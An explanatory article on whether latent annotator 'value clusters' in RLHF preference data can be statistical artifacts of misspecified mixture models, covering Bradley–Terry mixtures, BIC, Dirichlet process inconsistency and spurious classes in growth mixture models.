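# Can apparent value clusters among annotators be artifacts of model misspecification?

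## What do researchers mean by value clusters among annotators?

Annotators rate or compare the outputs of AI systems, or label texts, to supply data for training and evaluation. They often disagree. A value cluster is a group of annotators who disagree with the rest because they want different things from an AI system. Researchers can't observe these groups directly, so they infer them from the answers, usually with a mixture model. This is a statistical model that divides a population into several unseen groups, called latent classes, each with its own distribution of answers. Whether a latent class corresponds to a community with its own values depends on how the data were produced and how the model treats them.

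### From human answers to a reward model

Most of the data come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of adapting a language model to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on responses that people wrote. They then collect human judgments of the model's outputs and fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score, to those judgments. Value clusters arise at this second step. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

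The judgments take several forms. In a comparison, the annotator picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released a dataset of comparisons, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It holds 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. In a rating, the annotator scores each response separately. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gathered ratings from 1,500 people, who talked with language models on topics of their own choosing. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), those people came from 75 countries and moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. Researchers often turn ratings into comparisons. In one that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, the question was who the South African president is, and the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa beat the one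 naming Jacob Zuma. The third form is a label, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", on a single text.

The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Suppose $A$ has reward 2 and $B$ has reward 1. The difference is 1, and the model predicts that 73% of choices go to $A$. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. Fitting the model means searching for the $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice $r$ is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. It has to be a function of the text because, as Sun,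 Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out, developers usually compare each response only once, far too rarely to estimate a separate score for every response.

The formula has no term for the annotator. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that justifies leaving it out: each response has one fixed utility, annotators misjudge it by some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on any two responses is an independent draw from a logistic distribution. These assumptions imply that an annotator who departs from the shared ranking on one question is no more likely to depart in the same direction on the next, which is false for annotators with lasting preferences of their own.

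A Bradley–Terry model can be fitted even when it doesn't match the true choice probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit converges on the Bradley–Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That model can still mislead. In an example adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people value an option at +1 relative to the alternative, and 30% value it at −4. The average is −0.5, so on balance people are worse off with the option, but about 52% of choices favour it and the single fitted reward is slightly positive. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted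 72% of the majority's choices correctly but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Researchers look for clusters mainly to avoid this error of missing groups that exist.

### A mixture of reward models

A mixture of $K$ Bradley–Terry models gives each latent class its own reward function $r_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the population, with the shares adding up to one. For a single comparison, the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, writes the probability as a weighted average of the $K$ Bradley–Terry probabilities. An annotator who answers many questions stays in the same class throughout, so the likelihood of annotator $i$'s whole set of answers is

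$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^{+}_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^{-}_{ij})\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of comparisons the annotator made, $y^{+}_{ij}$ is the response they chose in comparison $j$, and $y^{-}_{ij}$ is the one they rejected. The product inside the sum does the work. Say there are two equally common classes, and each of an annotator's five answers has probability 0.7 under the first class and 0.4 under the second. The products are 0.168 and 0.010, so the annotator belongs to the first class with probability 94%. After one answer that figure would have been 64%.

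The product cannot be calculated without a record of who gave which answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that M-estimators, a family that covers most practical learning methods, cannot consistently estimate from anonymous data how much rewards vary between people. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough to make consistent estimation possible, but published datasets do not always provide them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset whose makers at first released only the mean score of five annotators and added the individual scores later.

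The within-class model is the part of a mixture model that describes how members of one class answer. Here it is a Bradley–Terry model with one reward function. The independence assumption that caused trouble for the single model still applies within each class. Under this assumption, members of a class share all their lasting tastes, and their answers differ only by chance. The mixture can represent a lasting difference between two people only by placing them in different classes, so a wrong within-class model tends to produce extra classes.

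Fitting the mixture means estimating which class each annotator belongs to and what each class prefers. Either would be easy to estimate if the other were known, so the expectation–maximisation algorithm alternates between them. It starts from a guess at the $K$ reward functions and the class shares. The expectation step computes each annotator's probability of belonging to each class, as in the example with five answers. The maximisation step refits each reward function to everybody's answers, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to that class, and resets each share to the average of those probabilities. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. A round never lowers the likelihood if both steps are computed exactly, but the algorithm can converge to a poor solution, so careful analysts run it from many starting points.

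*Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and colleagues with fitting Bradley–Terry models with latent structure this way in 1999, decades before language models. Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler version for language-model rewards. Their algorithm assigns each person entirely to the class that makes that person's answers most probable, then refits each reward model on its own members only. They mixed 60 simulated users from two groups with different preferences and set $K$ to 2. After the fourth round, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly. This is good evidence that it can recover two groups when two exist and the analyst supplies the number. The experiment did not include a population with only one group, so it doesn't show how often the algorithm would split a single group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) similarly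 fits one reward model per cluster, as a compromise between one per person and one for everybody.

### Choosing the number of classes

A larger $K$ never worsens the best achievable fit to the data at hand, so researchers need some other way to decide when to stop. According to *Growth Mixture Modeling with Measurement Selection* (2017), the most common measure by far is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

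$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2 \log \hat{L} + \nu \log n.$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the maximised likelihood, $\nu$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the sample size. The analyst fits the model for several values of $K$ and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. Suppose 300 annotators answer 50 questions each, and another class would add 21 parameters. The penalty rises by 21 × log 300, or about 120, so the extra class must raise the log-likelihood by at least 60, or 0.2 per annotator. This calculation sets $n$ to the number of annotators, following the convention in *Latent-Class Poisson-Lognormal Mixed Models for Clustering Multivariate Longitudinal Count Data* (2026). Setting $n$ to the number of answers, 15,000, would increase the required gain to about 101, and the same data could then yield fewer classes. For a reward model with billions of weights, the penalty would far exceed any plausible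 gain in fit, which may be one reason alignment papers often fix $K$ in advance.

A likelihood-ratio test compares $K$ classes with $K+1$ using twice the gain in log-likelihood. The usual chi-squared tables do not apply, because the smaller model is the larger one with one class's share set to zero. Analysts therefore simulate many datasets from the fitted $K$-class model and check how large a gain arises by chance.

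Held-out fit avoids penalties. The analyst hides some answers, fits the model to the rest and measures how well it predicts the hidden ones. This measure can be poor at distinguishing between models. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) compared a mixture with two fixed clusters against a model that infers the number of clusters, using film ratings. The mean probability of predicting a hidden preference correctly was 0.68, and the medians were 0.70 and 0.71. The two models performed almost identically, although the model that infers the number of clusters pointed clearly to two and the finite mixture left the number ambiguous.

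These three criteria compare different numbers of classes but keep the within-class model fixed. If BIC is lowest at three classes, three Bradley–Terry classes balance fit and complexity better than two or four. A single class with a different within-class model might do better still, but the analyst would have to fit it to find out.

To compute a person's silhouette score, let $a$ be their average distance to the other members of their cluster and $b$ their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which runs from −1 to 1. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, it is 0.33. The score is undefined at $K = 1$ because $b$ requires a second cluster, so an analyst who picks the $K$ with the best silhouette score can never conclude that there is only one group.

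Silhouettes are usually used with k-means, an algorithm that places $K$ centres among a set of points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats the last two steps. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) applies k-means to users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. The study kept the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times, represented each user's writing style as 768 numbers, and used silhouettes to choose three clusters. Those clusters describe how people write, and the votes must be analysed separately to find out whether members of different clusters also want different answers. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is fitted to the votes themselves and includes an explicit, testable model of how a person in a given class chooses. K-means includes no such model, and it will divide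 any set of points into as many clusters as the analyst requests, even if the points form a single, perfectly round cloud.

### Three claims in one phrase

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) states that modelling feedback as the product of several latent user types "identifies distinct preference clusters". Calling these value clusters implies that the differences between people are stable, fall into discrete groups and concern values. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

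An artifact, broadly, is a feature of the result that comes from the method rather than from the people. The clearest case is a spurious class, which matches no group of people and is added only to compensate for a wrong within-class model. It results from misspecification, a mismatch between the form a model assumes and the process that produced the data, and collecting more data does not fix the problem. But "artifact" means something slightly different for each of the three claims.

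A difference between annotators is stable if it persists when the same people answer the same question again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split in anonymous choices between two responses could arise in three ways that the data can't distinguish. Half the annotators may always prefer one response and half the other, each annotator may choose at random, or nobody may have a preference and the form may not have offered a way to say so. Repeated answers from one person help, but someone who is tired or hurried one afternoon can give fifty answers that are consistent with each other and don't predict what that person would answer a week later. A class is an artifact in this sense if its members would no longer be grouped together when they answered a second time.

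Annotators may not form discrete groups even when all their differences are lasting. Their values may vary by degree, as height does, and a mixture model will then approximate the continuous range by dividing it into groups. The differences are real, but the number of groups and the boundaries between them are artifacts. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to express opposing values, such as traditional versus secular-rational ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the distribution of people's scores had a single peak, near the balanced position. This is evidence against sharply separated groups, at least on those dimensions. Overlapping groups remain possible, because each person saw only 20 prompts, some on other topics, and scores averaged over so few choices are noisy enough to merge two nearby peaks into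 one.

The claim about values is the easiest to take for granted because each fitted class has a reward function, which looks like a description of what somebody wants. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency as ways annotators differ. Consistency enters the Bradley–Terry formula as a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference. With a difference of 2, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better response 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.2$ picks it 60% of the time, though both rank the responses identically. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) give the example of two shoppers going to the same electronics store, where one walks straight there and the other wanders into side corridors. A model that assumes both are equally consistent can wrongly assign the wanderer a different destination.

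Response habits cause similar problems in ratings and labels. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, and that pooling their scores confuses those habits with the reward. With labels, the corresponding habit is strictness, meaning how readily a rater applies a label such as "harmful", apart from how they rank the items. Here the artifact comes from mistaking a group with a shared response habit for a value cluster. The group may be real, stable and even discrete, and its members may still have the same values as everyone else. Some researchers look for such groups on purpose. For example, *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses expectation–maximisation to separate attentive users from casual ones, which is not a difference in values.

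## Why does a wrong model of the individual produce extra groups?

Fitting a mixture model means bringing its predicted distribution of answers as close as possible to the observed one. If the within-class model is right, one class per real group is enough. If it is wrong, a single class fits the data poorly even when everyone belongs to one group, and a second class can improve the fit. The usual criteria compare only numbers of classes, so the fit can be improved only by adding more of them.

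### One formula with two uses

Green (2017) distinguishes two uses of mixture models in *Introduction to finite mixtures*. In a direct application, the analyst believes that the population contains several groups, each with its own distribution of data. In an indirect application, the analyst only wants a flexible curve, and adds up simple curves until the total has the right shape. Both uses lead to the same formula, a weighted sum of the component curves, and therefore to the same likelihood for any dataset, so a good fit supports the overall curve without showing that its components are groups. Green warns that analysts are tempted to assign people to components even when they adopted the mixture only for convenience.

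This problem dates back to the first use of mixture models. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that the ratio of forehead to body length in female shore crabs had a lopsided distribution, and speculated that the population was diverging through evolution. The next year, Karl Pearson fitted two normal curves to the measurements. But two normal curves fit a lopsided distribution better than one, even if there is only one kind of crab.

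*Model Misspecification* (2008) isolates this effect by running the expectation–maximisation algorithm for normal mixtures on distributions that are not mixtures. The algorithm received the exact density instead of a sample, so sampling noise cannot explain the extra components. According to the paper, normal mixtures are often indistinguishable from single non-normal distributions.

Both uses can also appear to work on the same data. *The Standardization of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Direct and Indirect Applications* fits one model whose classes are subgroups, which differed mainly in reading skill, and another whose classes only absorb non-normality in a model that applies to everyone. BIC favoured two classes each time, with 10,133 for two subgroups against 10,188 for three, and 10,246 for two non-normality classes against 10,264 for one. The paper leaves the choice between the two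 interpretations to theory rather than fit.

### One skewed population fitted by two normal curves

Suppose a population of annotators contains no groups. Each annotator has a score for how harmful they find a set of texts, and the scores follow a gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale 1. This distribution has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, and a single smooth hump that peaks at 3 and has a long tail to the right.

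An analyst assumes that scores within a class are normally distributed. A single normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the data is symmetric, so it predicts too few very high scores, and it puts about 2% of people below zero, where nobody scores. Pearson's method, which matches the moments of the mixture to those of the data, instead gives two classes. One holds 91% of people and is centred on 3.55, the other holds 9% and is centred on 8.45, and both have a standard deviation of 1.41. This mixture has exactly the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis as the gamma distribution.

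The pair has a higher likelihood than the single normal curve. The single curve's average log-likelihood per person is 0.089 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the true distribution's, and the pair's is about 0.045 nats below. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the best pair, so it would do at least this well.

The output would also look convincing, but its class probabilities can't be evidence that there are two classes, because they are calculated on the assumption that there are. The fitted model puts an annotator with a score of 8 in the small class with probability 93%, and an annotator with a score of 4 in the large class with near certainty. A researcher might naturally call the small class "harm-sensitive" and look for what its members have in common. They would probably have something in common, since they all have high scores.

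### Why more data makes the error more likely

It might seem that BIC would guard against this, because it charges for every parameter. A second normal curve costs three: a mean, a variance and a share. If the extra class improves the fit by $\delta$ nats per observation, BIC favours it once

$$n\delta > \tfrac{3}{2}\ln n.$$

A population with a skewness of about 0.25, which few people would notice in a histogram, would produce a gain of roughly $\delta = 0.005$ nats per observation. With 1,000 observations, the total gain is 5 nats and the penalty is 10.4, so BIC correctly keeps one class. The gain and the penalty are equal at about 2,330 observations. With 10,000, the gain is 50 and the penalty is 13.8, so BIC favours two classes. In the gamma example, where the gain is at least 0.044 per observation, a sample of fewer than 200 people would typically be enough for BIC to favour two classes.

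When the within-class model is wrong, the gain in fit from an extra class grows in proportion to $n$, because each new observation adds to the evidence that one normal curve has the wrong shape. BIC's penalty for the extra class grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so more data makes BIC less reliable. If the within-class model is right, a superfluous class can fit only noise. The gain from fitting noise doesn't grow in proportion to $n$, and the penalty eventually exceeds it, so BIC becomes more reliable with more data.

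BIC is working as intended here, because two normal curves are closer to the true distribution than one. With enough data, they will also predict held-out scores better. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that, under misspecification, the distance between the model and the true distribution is typically not smallest at the true number of components.

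The same arithmetic applies to real groups. If a class for a small community with its own values improves the fit by 0.005 nats per observation, BIC will usually leave it out below 2,330 observations. BIC therefore tends to miss real groups in small samples and add false ones in large samples, and the size of the gain doesn't show whether a class is real. If a better within-class model cuts the gain from a false class to 0.0005 nats per observation, BIC usually won't add that class until there are about 31,000 observations.

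For annotators, the relevant gain is per person, summed over all of that person's answers. If someone answers 50 questions, a gain of only 0.0001 nats per answer is enough to reach 0.005 nats.

Extra classes also appear in simulations with modest sample sizes. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) simulated samples of 200 from two components and used BIC or a related criterion to choose between one, two and three. With normal errors, every method usually chose two. With other error distributions, the model that assumed normal errors tended to choose too many, especially when the data contained outliers. A model that estimated the shape of the errors from the data chose two more often.

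The false classes need not be small. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) describes a simulation with three true clusters in which a standard normal mixture found five, even after components with 10% of the data or less were discarded. *Consistency of Graphical Model-based Clustering* (2024) cites a 2019 result by Miller and Dunson that modelling a skewed component as normal also leads to too many clusters. Psychologists have run many simulations of this kind with growth models.

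### Extra groups from the prior

A different mechanism can add groups even when the within-class model is exactly right. Some analysts avoid choosing $K$ by using a Dirichlet process mixture, a Bayesian model with infinitely many components. They then treat the number of components that the data occupy as the number of groups.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, tested this reading in nearly the easiest possible case. The data come from one standard normal distribution, and the model correctly assumes normal components with a variance of 1. They proved that the probability the model assigns to a single cluster, given the data, goes to zero as the sample grows.

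Extra groups appear because of how the prior weights very small clusters. There are $n$ ways to split one person off from everybody else, and under the Dirichlet process with its standard setting, these splits together have about as much prior probability as leaving everyone in one cluster. The data provide little evidence against them, since a cluster of one is easy to fit. These splits alone keep the probability of a single cluster from approaching 1. Splits that separate two people, three people and so on add further terms, and their sum grows without limit.

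In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) extended the negative result to a wider family of priors and to many kinds of component, including binomial and multinomial distributions, so the problem also arises with discrete data. For this wider class they proved a weaker result, that the posterior doesn't settle on the true number. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises their theorem.

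These extra clusters are usually tiny, and *Consistency of Graphical Model-based Clustering* lists several ways of tuning the prior that restore the right count. A simpler option is to use a finite mixture and put a prior directly on the number of components. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, recommend this for counting groups because the posterior then settles on the true number under very general conditions, one of which is that the component distributions are right. If they are wrong, Miller and Harrison expected, but did not prove, that the estimated number would increase without limit as data accumulate.

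### The theorem of Cai, Campbell and Broderick

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) gave the proof in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. They consider a Bayesian finite mixture whose prior allows any number of components, and observations drawn independently from a distribution that is not exactly a finite mixture of the model's components. The theorem requires two further assumptions.

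The first condition is that mixtures of the model's components can approximate the true distribution as closely as one likes, and that the prior gives some probability to these close approximations. The second condition places three requirements on the family of components. Similar parameters must give similar distributions. Different sets of components and shares must produce different mixtures. As a component's parameters approach the limits of their allowed range, the component must become infinitely flat or infinitely narrow. Normal distributions with unknown mean and variance meet all three requirements.

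Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of every fixed number of components goes to zero as the data accumulate. The posterior keeps shifting toward larger numbers of components rather than settling on one that is slightly too high. This happens however small the misspecification is, though a smaller one delays it.

The proof has two steps. First, a classical theorem of Schwartz shows that the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution as the data grow. Second, for any number $k$, some region around the true distribution contains no mixture of $k$ or fewer components. If there were no such region, a sequence of these mixtures would approach the true distribution. If their parameters stayed bounded, the limit would itself be a mixture of at most $k$ components, which contradicts the assumption that the true distribution is not a finite mixture. If the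 parameters were unbounded, a component with a non-vanishing share of the population would become infinitely flat or infinitely narrow, and the sequence could not approach the true distribution. The posterior probability of $k$ or fewer components therefore goes to zero.

Cai and colleagues generated between 50 and 10,000 observations from one or two components, either normal or Laplace, and fitted normal mixtures to them. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve. Green notes that it is a continuous mixture of normal curves with the same centre and different variances, which helps explain why no finite number of normal curves reproduces it. The posterior settled on the correct number of components when the true components were normal, but moved to higher numbers as the sample grew when they were Laplace.

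They also replaced 1% or 10% of the data from a mixture of two normal distributions with draws from a Laplace distribution, and again the estimated number of groups kept rising. This test is slightly less clean than the first because the Laplace draws are a real third source of data. An estimate of three groups would therefore be defensible, but the rise beyond three is an error.

Two gene expression datasets, one of 3,008 mouse brain cells and the other of 203 human lung tissue samples, showed the same pattern. On small subsets (100 cells in the mouse data), the posterior matched the known number of types, but on larger subsets it overestimated that number. An analyst who used only a small subset would have got the right number and might have wrongly taken it as evidence that the model was correct.

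Many analysts set a maximum number of components. A counterpart of the theorem shows that, under similar conditions, the posterior then concentrates on that maximum, so the estimate is just the limit the analyst picked. When Cai and colleagues allowed between one and six components for the data from two Laplace distributions, the posterior moved to six.

### How much this matters at ordinary sample sizes

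Problems proved for infinite data do not always matter in practice, so Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) tested finite samples in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*. They simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 observations from four normal components. The Dirichlet process alone added only a few small clusters, and suitable methods for summarising the posterior removed them.

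A wrong within-class model caused larger errors. Chaumeny and colleagues fitted a model that treated the two measurements on each observation as unrelated within a class, although they were correlated in one of the true classes. In the fit they illustrate, the model used four overlapping components to represent that class. Even the summary method that most consistently reduced the number of clusters gave seven in most datasets instead of four.

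The mouse brain data, with ten genes and 3,005 cells of seven known types, showed the same contrast. The most probable number of clusters was eight when components allowed correlation. When they ruled it out, the number rose to 16 with a prior on the number of components and 18 with a Dirichlet process. The result of eight makes the theorem less discouraging, since the flexible model was surely still wrong but came within one of the number of known types.

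Bradley–Terry mixtures assume that members of a class differ only by chance, which is close to the assumption that failed here. Lasting differences between members of a class would therefore produce extra classes in the same way.

Chaumeny and colleagues also found that the false clusters mostly subdivided the real ones, which left the results fairly interpretable. This is of some use to a biologist who can merge subtypes afterwards, but less so for annotators, where the open question is often whether there is more than one group. They tested only normal components that were too restrictive, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of misspecification.

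### Does the theorem apply to feedback data?

The theorem applies to data that no finite mixture of the model's components can reproduce. Answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions may not meet this condition. $J$ questions have only $2^J$ possible answer sheets, and a latent class model that gives each class its own probability of "yes" on each question can match any distribution over them, if necessary by using one class per answer sheet. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the number of classes in such a model must grow forever.

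Suppose annotators decide whether each of five equally borderline texts is harmful. They differ only in their probability of answering "harmful", and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no groups. A model with one class predicts that 3% of people will label all five texts harmful, but the true figure is 17%, because strict annotators tend to label every text harmful. Adding a few classes is often enough to correct this error, even though the classes don't correspond to real groups.

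Three classes reproduce the data exactly: 28% of people use the label 11% of the time, 44% use it half the time, and 28% use it 89% of the time. This is possible because the distribution of answers to five such questions depends only on the first five moments of the distribution of strictness, and three suitably placed points can match five moments. The third class raises the log-likelihood by about 0.015 nats per annotator and adds six parameters, so three classes would start to have the better BIC at roughly 1,500 annotators. A fourth class would not improve the fit, even with a million annotators.

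The estimated number of groups levels off at three as the sample grows, even though the true number is one. This could fool a careful analyst, because a count that keeps rising with the sample is a warning sign, and this count stops rising. It depends instead on the length of the questionnaire. With ten questions of the same kind, an exact match takes six classes.

The theorem also requires different mixtures to give different distributions, and this condition can fail. Green points out that mixtures of binomial distributions don't generally meet it. For example, the even split that Saravanan and colleagues describe fits random choice and two opposed camps equally well. Cai and colleagues consider counting components ill posed in such a case.

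The theorem's other condition is that mixtures can approximate the truth as closely as one likes. Mixtures of Bradley–Terry classes can't always do this. In any such class, at most one person in eight will prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. If more than an eighth of annotators give these circular answers, perhaps because they judge each pair by a different feature, no number of Bradley–Terry classes can match the data. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the number of classes may or may not stop rising.

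Most feedback datasets, however, are not fixed questionnaires. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so new annotators bring new questions. This also breaks the theorem's assumption that all observations come from the same distribution. But the example with five and ten questions suggests that the number of classes could keep rising as the pool of questions grows. Ratings from 1 to 100 are closer to the continuous measurements in the experiments, and a model that assumes they are normally distributed within each class would probably behave much as it did there.

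## What happened when growth models were fitted to a single skewed population?

Psychologists encountered false classes while studying how people change over time. For example, a researcher might follow children's reading scores for several years to see whether there are slow, average and fast learners. In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that fitting the usual model for this question could produce two classes of learner even when the population had only one.

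### A curve for each class

A growth mixture model needs several measurements of each person. In its simplest form, person $i$'s score on occasion $t$ is

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_i t + e_{it},$$

where $a_i$ is the person's starting level, $b_i$ is their rate of change and $e_{it}$ is an error. Each latent class has its own average starting level and average rate, which together give the class a curve (here a straight line). Members of a class vary around that curve, and the model assumes that their starting levels, rates and errors all follow normal distributions. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Extending Growth Mixture Models Using Continuous Non-Elliptical Distributions*, write out the consequence: within a class, a person's whole set of scores is jointly normal, so the model for the population is a weighted sum of normal distributions.

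This within-class model is more flexible than the one in a Bradley–Terry mixture, because two members of the same class can differ permanently. Two children can be in the same class even if one starts ahead and stays ahead. But these lasting differences have to be normally distributed.

### Two classes from one population

Bauer and Curran (2003), in *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models*, simulated a single population with five measurements per person. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, reused that growth model and listed its settings. The average score rises from 1.0 to 4.2, by 0.8 per occasion. Starting levels have a variance of 1 and growth rates a variance of 0.2, and people who start higher tend to rise slightly faster. The error variance grows from 1.00 to 5.09,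 so lasting differences between people account for half of the variance in scores on every occasion.

One class was enough when the scores were normal. When Bauer and Curran made the scores non-normal, two-class models fitted better and looked like the best choice, even though everyone still came from the same population. The estimates within each class were largely uninterpretable.

The false classes can easily look like different kinds of development. In this population the standard deviation of the scores grows from 1.4 on the first occasion to 3.2 on the last. A class of people who are always two standard deviations above average would start at 3.8 and finish at 10.6, rising more than twice as fast as the average person. This steep curve would only reflect scores spreading out over time, but a researcher would see a small "high and accelerating" class and a large "normal" one. A fitted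 model would usually put the two curves closer together than this, since few people are in the upper tail on every occasion. According to *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a conference paper from April 2026, the spurious classes that non-normal data produce tend to be very small. This makes them hard to tell from the small groups that schools most want to find, such as children with unusual educational needs.

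Bauer and Curran also warned that false classes distort relationships with other variables, hiding some and creating others. Suppose parental income correlates at 0.30 with a normally distributed outcome. If an analyst splits people into two classes at the median of the outcome, the correlation within each class falls to about 0.19 because the outcome varies less there. The analyst might conclude that income matters little once class membership is known.

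### Muthén's checks and the rejoinder

*Psychological Methods* published three replies alongside the article. One of them, *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* (Muthén, 2003), recommended running further statistical tests and comparing the classes on variables outside the growth model. Classes whose members differ in background or later outcomes are more likely to be meaningful.

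The replies also included Rindskopf's *Mixture or Homogeneous?* (2003) and Cudeck and Henly's *A Realistic Perspective on Pattern Representation in Growth Data* (2003). Cudeck and Henly questioned the premise that there is a right number of classes to recover. They argued that every growth model is false to some degree, and that a false model can still summarise data and make predictions.

Bauer and Curran replied in *Overextraction of Latent Trajectory Classes* (2003) that model checks may not be able to distinguish a real mixture from a single non-normal population. This is to be expected, because a false class improves the fit by reproducing the skew in the data, so a two-class model will pass a check of whether it reproduces that skew.

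Comparing the classes on outside variables has a similar weakness. The two false classes in the previous section's skewed harm scores were about 2.45 standard deviations apart. If years of education had a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the classes would differ in education by about 0.7 standard deviations. This difference would be large and replicable even though the classes aren't real. It would show that education is related to the score, which a model with no classes could have shown just as well. Sterba and Bauer (2014) compared models that divide people into classes with models in which growth varies continuously. Both kinds recovered relationships with predictors about equally well, whichever kind had generated the data.

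Bauer and Curran conceded that a wrong model may be useful for description or prediction, but said it explains poorly. Cudeck and Henly's defence works for a researcher who only wants a summary. However, Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012), who surveyed applications of trajectory models, note that researchers often wish to interpret trajectory classes as literal subpopulations.

### How often the criteria chose two classes

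Guerra-Peña and colleagues measured the error rates in 2020. They generated 500 samples per condition from Bauer and Curran's growth model and fitted a one-class and a two-class model to each sample. Skewness measures asymmetry and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and both are 0 for a normal distribution. The mildly non-normal condition had a skewness of 1 and a kurtosis of 2. The harm scores in the previous section were similar, with a skewness of 1 and a kurtosis of 1.5. The researchers describe such values as common in social science data.

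The table gives the percentage of samples in which BIC and the bootstrap likelihood-ratio test, which uses simulated datasets, wrongly chose two normal classes.

| People | Normal data: BIC | Normal data: bootstrap | Skewness 1, kurtosis 2: BIC | Skewness 1, kurtosis 2: bootstrap | Skewness 1.6, kurtosis 4: BIC | Skewness 1.6, kurtosis 4: bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 3% | 68% | 3% | 32% | 2% |
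| 200 | 9% | 3% | 9% | 2% | 15% | 4% |
| 800 | 3% | 3% | 15% | 14% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 3% | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

With samples of 200 or more people, BIC becomes more accurate as the sample grows if the data are normal and less accurate if they are skewed, as the arithmetic in the previous section predicts. That arithmetic doesn't explain BIC's high error rates at 50 people, because they also occur with normal data. Unstable estimates probably cause them.

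The bootstrap test is almost perfectly calibrated on normal data but useless on large skewed samples, because it simulates its reference datasets from a one-class normal model, which has no skew. A small p-value on skewed data therefore correctly indicates that one *normal* class doesn't fit, but it doesn't imply that there are two groups.

Other criteria did worse. Akaike's information criterion, which penalizes each parameter less than BIC does, chose two classes in at least 72% of samples even when the data were normal. A version of BIC with a smaller sample-size penalty was wrong in 99% of samples of 50. The adjusted Lo–Mendell–Rubin test, which replaces the bootstrap's simulations with an approximate formula, was wrong in 10% to 22% of normal samples and 87% of mildly skewed samples of 3,200. So the extra tests available to researchers in Muthén's tradition do not solve the normal model's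 problem of finding spurious classes.

The skew had only a small effect on fit per person. With 3,200 people and normal data, adding a second class made the average BIC worse by about 22.5. With mildly skewed data, it made the average BIC better by about 21.9. BIC counts twice the log-likelihood, so this 44.4-point difference amounts to roughly 22 nats, or 0.007 per person. That is much less than the 0.044 in the example of harm scores, because a second class here has to shift a person's whole curve and can capture only the skew shared across the five occasions. The effect was still large enough to make BIC wrongly favor a second class in 86% of samples of that size.

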